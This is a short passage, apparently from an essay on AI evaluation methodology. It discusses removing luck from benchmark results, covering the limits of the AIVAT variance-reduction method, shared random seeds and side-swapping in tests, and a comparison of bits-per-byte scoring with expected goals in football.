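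AIVAT can remove the luck of the cards because the probability of every card is known. For most benchmarks, nobody knows the distribution that the questions came from, so nobody can calculate how much a particular set favored one model. The method is better suited to a model's own random choices, since its developer could record the probability of every word. But the correction would also need an estimate of how each word changed the chance of success, which is hard to make for a long program. Results in real work also depend on other people's decisions and computer failures, whose probabilities are usually unknown.

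Evaluators can still control the randomness that their own software introduces. If a test uses random numbers to set the starting position or a simulated customer's behavior, they can give every model the same numbers, as in Zang's soccer simulation. In a two-player game, the models can swap sides.

For the rest, an evaluator has to judge which part of a result was luck, as McCracken did. Bits-per-byte scores the probability that a model gives to the correct answer but not whether the model produces that answer, much as expected goals measures the quality of chances but not how well players finish them.
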